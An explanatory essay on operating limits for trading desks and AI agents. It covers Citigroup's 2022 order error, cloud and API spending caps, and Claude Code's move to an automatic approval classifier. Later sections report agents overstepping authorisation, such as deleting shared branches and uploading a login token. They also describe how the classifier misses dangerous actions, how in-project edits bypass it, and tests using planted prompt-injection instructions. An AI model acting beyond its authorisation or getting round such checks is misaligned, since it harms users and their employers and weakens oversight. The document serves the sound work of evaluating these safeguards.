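The trader discovered the mistake before anyone assigned to monitor trades. The team responsible for the desk's orders was on leave, and its stand-ins did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. They were busy answering clients' questions about the fall in the market and phoning other desks to find out what had caused it. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

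The FCA fined the company £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The error itself cost Citigroup $48 million. The FCA criticised the missing hard block, the $2 billion limit, the design of the pop-up and the monitoring. The PRA put more weight on the preceding four years, in which it had repeatedly told the company that its controls were too weak. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody in the region was checking whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

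Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup added a hard block of $4 billion on the total and cut the limit for each company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million. It could have made both changes years earlier at little cost.

### Separating the limit-setter from the desk

A trader usually receives a share of the profits as a bonus, while the bank's owners bear most of a large loss, so the trader has a reason to want looser limits than the owners would choose. The usual remedy is to have the limits set by someone whose pay doesn't depend on the desk's profits. Banks often describe the arrangement as three lines of defence: the business manages its own risks, separate risk and compliance staff challenge it, and internal auditors examine both.

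Independent review of trading limits can be weak in practice. Citigroup's business staff reviewed the limits on electronic trading once a year and had to justify each value, and a risk team was supposed to challenge their reasoning. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority reports that there was not always evidence that the team had done so.

In another part of the same company, traders changed the maximum size in a system that quotes prices to clients about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021. Each change needed a committee's approval, but the traders didn't know this and never asked for it. Only 31 of the changes raised the maximum, so few of them allowed more risk. Still, the case shows that a rule about who may change a limit has little effect if the software lets anyone change it.

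A desk may also loosen a limit because the market has changed. Citigroup's trading system suspended orders in a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived, and staff on the electronic execution desk had to release them. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, that desk raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. This was a reasonable response to an unusual market, but nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error of May 2022, more than two years later. The control suspended only eight orders that day, and the FCA found that it would have stopped more at 5%. JPMorgan's temporary VaR limit, by contrast, had an end date, although the new model made it irrelevant.

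Independence would have made less difference to the errors at Knight and Citigroup. No one at Knight wanted the four million trades, and Citigroup's trader had nothing to gain from selling $444 billion of shares. Protection against mistakes depends more on whether a limit covers the total and can stop an order automatically. Independence matters most in a case like JPMorgan's, where people had a reason to argue that the limit was wrong, and some of their arguments sounded technical and plausible.

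### When a limit blocks a good trade

Traders object that tight limits also stop legitimate business, and that blocking a trade can itself be dangerous. Citigroup's trader intended the sale as a hedge, which would have reduced the bank's risk. If a limit stops a hedge, the bank stays exposed until someone resolves the problem.

An earlier incident at Citigroup supports them. In May 2018 a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank, and Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for two million shares, with no maximum price. The sale and the remaining purchase missed the close. Citigroup's buying pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup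 lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit was not unreasonable, but Citigroup's software didn't check orders against it, and its monitoring system didn't show that the two orders belonged together.

Removing a limit that seems unnecessary can be risky. In January 2021 Citigroup's business staff asked for the removal of some checks that another system already performed. A software bug also switched off the control on duplicate orders. In May the system sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share, and it had generated more than a million orders by the time staff stopped it. Refineries use management-of-change reviews to look for such side effects, though a review could easily have missed the bug.

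The objection is strongest against limits close to the size of normal trades, and much weaker against a hard limit far above that size, of the kind Citigroup lacked. New York's $4 billion block was almost 70 times the size of the sale the London trader intended, so it would rarely interfere with such a trade, but it would have stopped the $444 billion basket. It would not have stopped a mistaken order for $3 billion. Catching errors of that size depends on soft limits, which work only if people read the warnings. In November 2020 another trader on the London desk had clicked through a warning that turned out to matter, and explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data. Hospital staff reacted to infusion pump alerts in much the same way.

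### Guidance on AI agents

Regulators have so far dealt with AI agents mainly by pointing to existing rules. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers, discusses agents in *GenAI*, the generative AI chapter of its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The chapter warns that an agent may act beyond the authority its user has or intended to give it, and that its reasoning may be hard to trace afterwards. Firms "may wish to consider" where a human should oversee the agent and how to track and restrict its actions. The chapter gives no numerical limits for orders, positions or losses, and does not say who in a firm should set them.

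FINRA's later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes how brokers are using agents and says it creates no new requirements. FINRA's rules and the securities laws apply whatever technology a firm uses. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that FINRA also invited firms to explain how they are approaching agents, so more guidance may follow.

Existing rules already cover much of the trading an AI agent might do. An agent's order that reaches an American exchange through a broker must pass the thresholds that Rule 15c3-5 requires, just as a person's order does. The British definition of algorithmic trading covers any computer algorithm that decides, with little or no human intervention, whether to place an order or at what time, price or quantity. An AI agent that trades on its own seems to fit that definition. If so, a regulated firm would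 have to set limits before deploying it, control the price, value and number of its orders, monitor it in real time, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

These rules specify what kinds of limits an agent needs, but the firm chooses the numbers. Citigroup was subject to the same British rules in 2022, when its limit for a single company's shares was $2 billion.

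## Cloud quotas and spending caps on AI services

Cloud providers set the initial limits, known as quotas, on the computing a customer can rent, whereas a bank chooses most of its own trading limits. Many AI agents run on a model that another company hosts, so each step they take uses part of a quota and adds to a bill. Spending caps on these services limit the cost of running an agent but don't restrict what the agent buys.

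### How a cloud quota works

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, gives every customer account a default quota for each service. The quota is the maximum number of resources or operations the account may use, and AWS refuses requests that would exceed it. Most quotas apply separately in each Region, AWS's term for a geographic area with its own data centres. Customers can ask for an increase in some quotas, and AWS may approve, partially approve or deny the request. Other quotas are fixed, including the limit of 20 open requests for quota increases per account, which AWS's *Service Quotas endpoints and quotas* lists.

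A per-Region quota allows a higher total when an account uses several Regions. An account limited to 10 servers per Region, for example, can run 200 across 20 Regions.

AWS's *Introducing Service Quotas* (2019) says that quotas exist to keep the service reliable for all customers and to protect each customer from unintentional spending. AI companies also mention fraud and abuse. A provider that bills after use also has a reason to start new customers on low quotas, since some of them will not pay.

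Most of the reasons providers set quotas and spending caps concern their own capacity and money. Even when a limit is meant to protect the customer, the provider doesn't know how much that customer can afford to lose. A dental practice that expects to spend $40 a month on its office agent gets little protection from a $500 limit, while a large software company might exceed the same limit in an hour of normal work. AWS's advice to customers deals more with limits that are too low than with limits that are too high. *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* rates the risk of not tracking quotas as high, because a customer whose traffic changes may reach a quota and lose service.

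### Tiers that rise with payment

OpenAI and Anthropic assign each organisation that uses their APIs to a tier with a monthly spending limit and a set of rate caps. The figures below, from OpenAI's and Anthropic's *Rate limits* documents, were current in November 2026.

| Provider | Tier | How a customer reaches it | Monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Free | Be in a supported country | $100 |
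| OpenAI | Build | Buy $5 of credit in total | $500 |
| OpenAI | Launch | Buy $100 in total | $5,000 |
| OpenAI | Grow | Buy $500 in total | $200,000 |
| Anthropic | Start | Automatic, from usage history and account standing | $500 |
| Anthropic | Build | Same | $1,000 |
| Anthropic | Scale | Same | $200,000 |
| Anthropic | Custom | Agreement with Anthropic | None |

OpenAI moves a customer up automatically when its total purchases reach the threshold, so someone who has spent $500 over two years has a monthly limit of $200,000 without having asked for it. Anthropic's criteria are less specific, but it also raises the tier of customers who come through AWS as they build up a history of paid invoices. Payment history is reasonable evidence that a customer will pay the next bill, but not that the customer's agents are well tested or that anyone is watching them.

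OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that requests also fail when an organisation's prepaid credits run out. A customer who buys $50 of credit at a time and hasn't arranged automatic top-ups can therefore lose only what is left of the $50.

Rate caps give much less protection against a large bill. On Anthropic's Scale tier, Claude Opus 5.5 can produce up to 2 million tokens a minute. Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that a million tokens of output cost $10, and ignore the cost of input:

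2 million tokens a minute × $10 per million = $20 a minute

$200,000 ÷ $20 = 10,000 minutes, or about seven days

On the Start tier, the cap is 400,000 tokens a minute, so a runaway agent could reach the $500 monthly limit in about two hours. The rate cap only determines how long the customer has to notice the problem.

The choice of which tokens count toward a cap can matter as much as the size of the cap. Anthropic's input caps generally exclude text read from a cache of recently processed input. If 80% of a customer's input comes from the cache, a cap of 2 million tokens a minute allows the customer to send 10 million a minute. The customer still pays for the cached tokens, but at a lower price.

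### Alerts and hard caps

Customers can set lower limits of their own. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification while requests continue, from a hard spend limit, which makes requests fail. To create a hard limit, the customer must enter a monthly figure and also switch on enforcement. Anyone with permission to manage the organisation's or the project's settings can set, raise or remove the limit.

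Anthropic lets a customer set a spending limit below its tier's cap and divide its account into workspaces with separate limits. A company could put an experimental agent in one workspace and its customer service agent in another, so that if the first gets stuck in a loop, it doesn't use up the second's money. This only works if the company sets a limit on the experimental agent's workspace, since a workspace without one can use the whole organisation's allowance. The default workspace can't have a spending limit.

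The agent therefore cannot exceed a cap that the customer sets, but the customer's administrator can change it. Only the provider can raise the tier's limit. An agent with an administrator's credentials could change the customer's cap itself. For example, Anthropic lets customers change a workspace's rate caps through software, so an agent with access to that function could in principle raise its own. The American rule for brokers closes a similar gap by giving the broker sole authority over the financial controls.

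OpenAI at one point changed its project budgets from hard caps to alerts. One user set a project's monthly budget at $1 and found that requests kept going through after a warning email. The user's post, *Project limits not being respected*, adds that OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits were no longer hard. In 2025, ea016 pointed out in *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings* that if a thief obtained an access key belonging to a customer on the highest tier, the customer had no way to limit the bill to less than $200,000 a month. OpenAI now offers hard limits again, but before it restored them, a customer who had set a budget under the old system could have kept relying on it even though it no longer blocked requests.

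Hard caps can also stop an agent halfway through a job, leaving some records updated and others not. When an organisation reaches its Anthropic tier's monthly spending limit, its requests fail until the first day of the next month unless Anthropic grants a higher limit. Many agents automatically retry failed requests, which won't help in this case and can make things worse under short-term rate caps, since OpenAI counts failed requests towards the cap. An alert at, say, half the budget gives staff time to decide whether the spending is legitimate, if they read it.

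### Why a token budget can overshoot

OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed even a hard cap because enforcement takes a moment to spread through its systems. A budget that the customer's own software enforces has a more basic problem. *Agent Contracts* points out that the software can't determine a call's cost until the call ends.

The possible overshoot is easy to calculate. Let B be the budget, m the most that one call can cost and k the number of calls running at the same time. If the software starts a new call whenever recorded spending is below B, then:

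final spending < B + k × m

With a budget of $100, calls that cost up to $2 and five agents working at once, spending could approach $110. The software can avoid this by setting aside the full $2 before each call and rejecting any call that would exceed the remaining budget. It will then block some calls that would have cost only 20 cents. It also needs a reliable maximum cost per call, which requires a limit on the length of the model's answer.

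Providers can count tokens more easily than their customers can. Anthropic counts output tokens toward its rate limits as the model generates them, and some providers send customers a running total. *Agent Contracts* argues that customers still cannot reserve tokens in advance, or stop a model partway and keep the partial output.

In one of the paper's experiments, three agents worked in sequence on each of 50 research topics. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the software halted it. In another experiment, agents wrote and revised code for 70 problems, once with tight limits and once with looser ones. The tighter limits reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60% to 52.9%. This difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The token budget was 50,000,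 well above average use even without it, so much of the reduction probably came from the other changes. The tightly limited agents had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, and their instructions stated how much budget remained.

An overshoot of one call is small compared with the cost of having no budget. *Agent Contracts* describes an unnamed engineering team that deployed four research agents in late 2025. Two of the agents asked each other for clarification in a loop for eleven days before anyone noticed. The bill was $47,000, or about $4,300 a day. The team had set no budget or stopping condition and wasn't monitoring costs in real time. At that average rate, a monthly cap of $1,000 would have stopped the agents in less than six hours, but a tier limit of $200,000 would have had no effect.

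All eight agent-building frameworks that the paper compares can limit the number of steps and the running time. The paper finds that none has a built-in dollar budget, so a team that wants one has to build it or use the provider's.

### The dispute over Claude's weekly limits

Subscription customers pay a flat fee, so the provider bears the cost of heavy use and has a stronger reason to set limits. On 28 July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers to Claude, its AI model. These would start a month later, in addition to existing limits that reset every five hours.

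In an email that Stark Insider reproduced, Anthropic said the change would affect less than 5% of users. It blamed account sharing, reselling of access, and "advanced usage patterns like running Claude 24/7 in the background". In another statement, which Willison (2025) quoted, Anthropic cited a user on a $200 plan who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage".

Developers objected that Anthropic was punishing many people for the actions of a few, VentureBeat reported, and the limits also raised doubts about long-running projects. The objection is partly justified because a weekly limit restricts two different kinds of use. Sharing and reselling accounts broke Anthropic's rules, but running an agent all day was costly and allowed, and Anthropic called such uses "remarkable" and wanted to enable them. On the other hand, a flat price can't cover unlimited use by agents that run around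 the clock, and Anthropic's own 5% estimate implied that most subscribers would notice nothing.

Anthropic later changed the limits several times. On 13 May 2026 it temporarily raised the weekly limits for Claude Code, its programming agent, by 50%. The increase was supposed to end on 13 July. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) counts at least four successive end dates, the last being 13 September. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gave another, 19 August.

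On 29 August Anthropic announced that it was "permanently raising" the standard limits by 25% from 14 September. The second part of the announcement stated that this was a 17% reduction compared with that day's limits. Both figures are right. If the standard limit is 100, the temporary one was 150 and the new one is 125:

(125 − 100) ÷ 100 = 25%

(125 − 150) ÷ 150 ≈ −17%

The software developer Manton Reece (2026) had to read the announcement several times before concluding that it was bad news. Some users called it a lie, but paddo disagrees, because Anthropic disclosed the reduction in the same thread, and says the mistake was extending the temporary limit repeatedly. Over sixteen weeks, subscribers' expectations drifted until they saw that limit as normal, so the planned return to the old one looked like a cut.

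paddo also argues that on a flat plan the limit is the real price. One subscriber whom he cites paid $800 a month for usage that would have cost an estimated $12,000 at the rates for the programming interface. When Anthropic lowers the limit, such a customer gets less for the same money. Customers can't easily check how much less, because the announcement gave percentages and no number of tokens for each plan.

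At the end of October, Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its most expensive plan, which it renamed Ultra. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that the price and weekly allowance stayed the same. An agent on that plan can now work in longer bursts but can't do more in a week.

### When the quota check itself fails

Every request to Google Cloud passes through Service Control, which checks whether the customer has permission and is within its quota. On 12 June 2025, Service Control crashed worldwide, affecting web checkout and payments at the booking-software company Ventrata. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report.

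Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control on 29 May. It released the code region by region, but nothing triggered the check during the rollout, so a bug in it went unnoticed. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a quota policy change with some blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied the policy to every region within seconds. When Service Control read the blank fields, it crashed, restarted and crashed again.

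Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. Recovery in one large American region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they depended on. Gmail, Google Drive and Spotify were among the services affected, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025). Some customers also lost the monitoring tools they would have used to see what was wrong.

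Google released code gradually but applied new policies everywhere almost immediately, treating a change to a limit as less dangerous than a change to the code. A refinery's management of change rule makes no such distinction, though a review would have helped only if someone had tested the policy or noticed the blank fields. Google promised to roll out policy data in stages, with time to detect errors.

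It also promised that Service Control would "fail open", meaning that requests go through when a check isn't working. This is sensible for a quota that protects capacity, since a few hours without the check will usually do less harm than a worldwide outage. The choice is harder for a cap on an agent's spending. If the cap fails open, a runaway agent can keep spending until someone repairs the cap. If it fails closed, every agent that depends on it stops, including those doing urgent work.

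## Claude Code's move from human approval to an automatic check

Cloud quotas and spending caps limit how much an agent uses, but not what it does to the files and systems it can reach. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, usually works on a developer's own computer and can run almost any command the developer could type, so its most important limit has been the rule for when it must ask for approval. Until August 2026, a person decided by default whether to approve each request. Since then, Anthropic has made a second AI model the default approver, plan by plan.

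*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, reports that Claude Code could originally read files in the folder where the user started it, but needed approval to edit a file, run a command or read files elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls these defaults "purposefully conservative".

Each approval request was a soft limit, and users could reduce how many they received. An allow rule approves every command of a given form, and a "don't ask again" option at the prompt has a similar effect. The --dangerously-skip-permissions startup flag turns off nearly all the checks. The first time someone uses it, a dialog prompts them to accept responsibility for what the agent does.

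Some allow rules cover far more than they seem to. A rule for the command "npm test" lets Claude run a project's tests, but a rule for any command that begins with "python" lets it run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger.

### How users loosened the limit

Anthropic measured the change in a study of millions of interactions, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By the 750th session, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also stopped Claude partway through its work more often. According to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the study, they interrupted about 9% of turns (the work Claude does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions.

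These figures compare different people as well as different stages of experience. The approval data covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 had averaged more than four a day. These heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Nearly all of these users had a broad rule, with 5% of all active command-line users allowing every command and another 43% allowing a whole programming language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

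Anthropic reported that users who still received approval requests granted 93% of them in March 2026 and 97% in August. Most of what a programming agent does is harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also reported that users rejected 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks but 3% of its requests to take a single action. This suggests that people read plans more closely, but they also reject plans because they would prefer a different design, so the gap doesn't measure inattention to danger.

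### Trust or drift

Anthropic attributes the loosening mainly to trust. It describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its evidence includes the longest 0.1% of turns, which grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases. If the models' abilities had been holding users back, turn length might have jumped when a new model came out. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic also notes that the default required manual approval, so part of the change may be users adjusting the product to their preferences.

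A competing explanation is set-point drift. Anthropic's default remained "ask", but users removed irritating permission prompts one at a time, and in most cases nobody decided that Claude should be free to run any program without a check. Smooth growth fits this explanation too, because people get used to an agent gradually whether or not it deserves their confidence.

The interruptions are the best evidence that users trust Claude Code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users step in more often when something looks unusual, and Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* finds the data more nuanced than the idea that nobody reviews anything. But users who have switched off the prompts can object only by interrupting, so some of the rise in interruptions may replace refusals they would once have made at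 a prompt. Interruptions also come after the agent has started, so they are usually in time to correct a badly designed function but not to prevent the deletion of a database.

The allow rules, however, suggest that some users give the agent more permission than they realise. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, many users set up blanket rules for convenience. A developer who approves all Python commands to get through an afternoon's work has probably not decided to let the agent send files to strangers. The same developer can still be watching the agent more skilfully than before.

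### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 for people who would otherwise skip the approval checks. A classifier, which is a language model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block", takes over most approvals. Anthropic had kept a log of Claude's misbehaviour inside the company. In one case the agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and in another it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help and went further than the user wanted.

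Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, gives the order of the checks as of November 2026. With some exceptions, it is this:

1. The program applies the user's and the organisation's permission rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt for the user, and a narrow allow rule lets the action through. Auto mode sets aside broad allow rules, such as the one for all Python commands, and restores them when the user leaves the mode.
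2. The program allows actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder. Edits to certain sensitive files, including Claude Code's own settings, don't get this free pass.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and requests to websites.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

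In the March design, the classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers with a single word, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass. If it flags one, the model receives the same material again and reasons at length before deciding. Running the second stage only on flagged actions saves compute, and the longer reasoning removes most of the false alarms.

Suppose a user writes "clean up old branches". Claude lists the branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete those that match a pattern. The command is neither a read nor an edit to a project file, so it goes to the classifier. The classifier should block it because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

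The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations. Anthropic left these out so that Claude couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also left out the results of the actions, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker can plant instructions there, which is called prompt injection. A separate program scans incoming text for prompt injection and adds a warning before Claude reads the text.

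Because the classifier doesn't see results, it can't always tell where Claude got a detail. If Claude cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, Claude may have looked it up or made it up. Anthropic tried including the missing material and found that the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When it left out the user's messages too, the classifier missed less but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. By November the classifier also received CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that a project keeps for the agent.

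### Fixed rules and adjustable ones

The classifier follows a fixed template, written by Anthropic, that explains how to work out what an action does and what counts as the user's permission. In March, customers could fill in three parts of the template: the places to trust, the actions to block and the exceptions. Block rules are now either soft or hard. The user can clear a soft block by asking for the specific action, so "force-push this branch" authorises Claude to overwrite the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Neither a request nor an exception clears a hard block. The built-in hard block covers sending code or secrets outside, and a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

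| Part of the envelope | Who sets it | Who else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | Anthropic, by default | The user, or an administrator for a whole organisation |
| Availability of auto mode | Anthropic, which can switch it off from its servers | An administrator can disable it for the organisation |
| Fixed part of the classifier's instructions | Anthropic | Nobody |
| Trusted places, block rules and exceptions | Anthropic supplies the defaults | Administrators and users can add their own or replace the defaults |
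| Deny rules in an organisation's managed settings | The administrator | Nobody else |
| Return to manual approval after 3 or 20 blocks | Anthropic | Nobody |

Administrators don't fully control the classifier's rules. Claude Code combines the organisation's and the user's lists of rules, and an exception overrides a soft block, so a developer can write an exception that cancels the employer's soft block. Anthropic tells organisations to use a deny rule in managed settings for anything that must never happen. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls managed policy the only control that users can't unset.

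A hard deny is a sentence that a language model has to apply, so it is not quite a hard limit as defined here. The model can fail to recognise a forbidden action in an unfamiliar form. A user can also delete the built-in rule by writing a personal list of hard denies without the marker for Anthropic's defaults. A deny rule, by contrast, is ordinary software that runs before the classifier, but it can miss a command written in an unexpected way.

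Users can also set a boundary in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions. But that boundary can disappear when the program summarises older messages in a long session, much as Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw did.

Claude can't override the check. The default rules tell the classifier to block attempts to change the agent's own permissions or to start another agent with safeguards switched off. Someone who publishes code also can't switch on auto mode for the people who download it, because Claude Code ignores that setting in a project's own files.

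### From option to default

Auto mode began as an option for a few customers and became the default in about six months. The table combines dates from Anthropic's announcements and release notes.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode starts as a research preview on the Team plan |
| 10 July | It becomes available to all users |
| 14 August | It becomes the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
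| 25 September | It becomes the default for interactive sessions through other companies' clouds |
| 28 September | It becomes the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |
| Late October | It starts to become the default in most of Anthropic's other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

Anthropic made the decision itself and published its main evidence on 7 August, a week before the change took effect. The change mainly affected people who had never chosen a starting mode. Those who had already chosen another mode kept it, though some received a one-time offer to switch. Customers using Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

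In July, Anthropic renamed the mode that prompts the user about each action from "default" to "Manual". The settings file still accepts "default" as a name for this mode, although it is no longer the default.

On 29 September, Anthropic made some unattended runs start in auto mode if nobody had chosen a mode, but it later reversed this. By November they started in manual mode, where the program refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or other software approves it. Anthropic also loosened a safeguard on unattended runs that do use auto mode. In March, such a run ended when it reached the block threshold, but by November the program refused the action and let Claude continue.

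Many of the rules also changed, some becoming looser and others stricter. In March the default rules blocked Claude from pushing code directly to a project's main branch. By November they allowed it, though the classifier still checked what the push contained. But new rules covered disabling security tests, merging changes that no human had approved and requesting a cloud machine's own credentials. Customers who keep the defaults receive each revision automatically, so their operating envelope may change without any visible change to their settings page.

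Anthropic had commercial as well as safety reasons for the change. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes human review of every command as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes, though these users chose the mode and may have been more productive to begin with. Some employers have made the choice for their staff. Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees.

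### How much the check misses

Anthropic argues that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most critical independent test, examined the March version. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested a later version for Anthropic. The results look contradictory because the two tests used different actions.

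| Test | Dangerous actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 that Claude attempted in employees' real sessions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | A clearly dangerous command shown to each of 1,053 testers | 11% |
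| Apollo Research, August 2026 | Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions, after fixes | 7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real attempts to do more than the user had authorised. The classifier missed about nine of only 52 such actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic found these cases when an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

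In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, when a user wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

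Ji and colleagues built their test around this weakness. They wrote 128 requests for work on servers and software deployment that made the user's aim clear but left open which items to change, how far the effects might spread or how risky the action was. Claude made 253 changes, and the researchers compared each with a reference answer about what the user had authorised. The classifier did not check 93 of them because auto mode automatically allows edits to files inside the project. When Claude lacked the usual command for a job, it often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. The miss rate on clean-up tasks was 92.9%.

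The edits that skipped the classifier explain only part of the result. Of the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Both error rates are high, which means the classifier has trouble telling dangerous actions from harmless ones.

The 81% failure rate applies to vague instructions, and Ji and colleagues don't present it as an estimate for ordinary use. How much it matters depends on how often developers give vague instructions, which none of these tests measures. Auto mode also nudges Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, though a question would often be the best safeguard when instructions are vague. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work, but edits inside the project still mostly bypass it.

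The tests also covered different versions of the classifier. The March classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by November the default was Sonnet 5. Customers can now choose another model. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares ways of approving agents' actions, runs auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. Results from that set-up apply to Anthropic's rules and program, but not to the check that most customers use.

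### People against the classifier

To compare the miss rate with how people would have done, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour the company was measuring. They worked in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which was harmless to approve, and recorded the answer.

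| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier caught 937, or 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers showed approval fatigue within sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed level. Citigroup's trader had faced a similar problem, overriding hundreds of the 711 alerts with a single click.

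The study's design probably exaggerates the gap. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer working on a company's live database has more reason to read the prompt. Since the planted commands were clearly dangerous, the study also avoided the disputes over consent that caused most of the classifier's errors in March. Anthropic reports only how many dangerous commands each side caught, not how many harmless ones each refused. Even so, the testers missed so many obvious dangers that routine prompts are hard to defend as a strong safeguard. The study doesn't show how the classifier compares with an attentive expert, and Anthropic said in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

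Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

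This supports the tester study but is weaker evidence of cause, because users chose their own mode at that time, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or less dangerous tasks. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't mean that one manual session in 16 ended in serious damage.

Some of the harm in such cases falls on people who never chose a mode. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers (isolated environments in which programs run) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. If it had missed them, colleagues would have lost their work. Anthropic warns customers that the mode doesn't guarantee safety and recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. So when the check fails at another company,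 the developer, their employer and the employer's customers bear most of the loss.

### Planted instructions and OpenAI's Auto-review

Tests of deliberate attacks have to separate the agent's own resistance from the check's contribution. Apollo spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never received. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The gain on the unseen attacks suggests that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had used.

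Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, whose Auto-review mode is the counterpart of Claude Code's auto mode. The testers ran 72 scenarios 10 times each. In each scenario, a web page or other source contained planted instructions, such as to leak private data.

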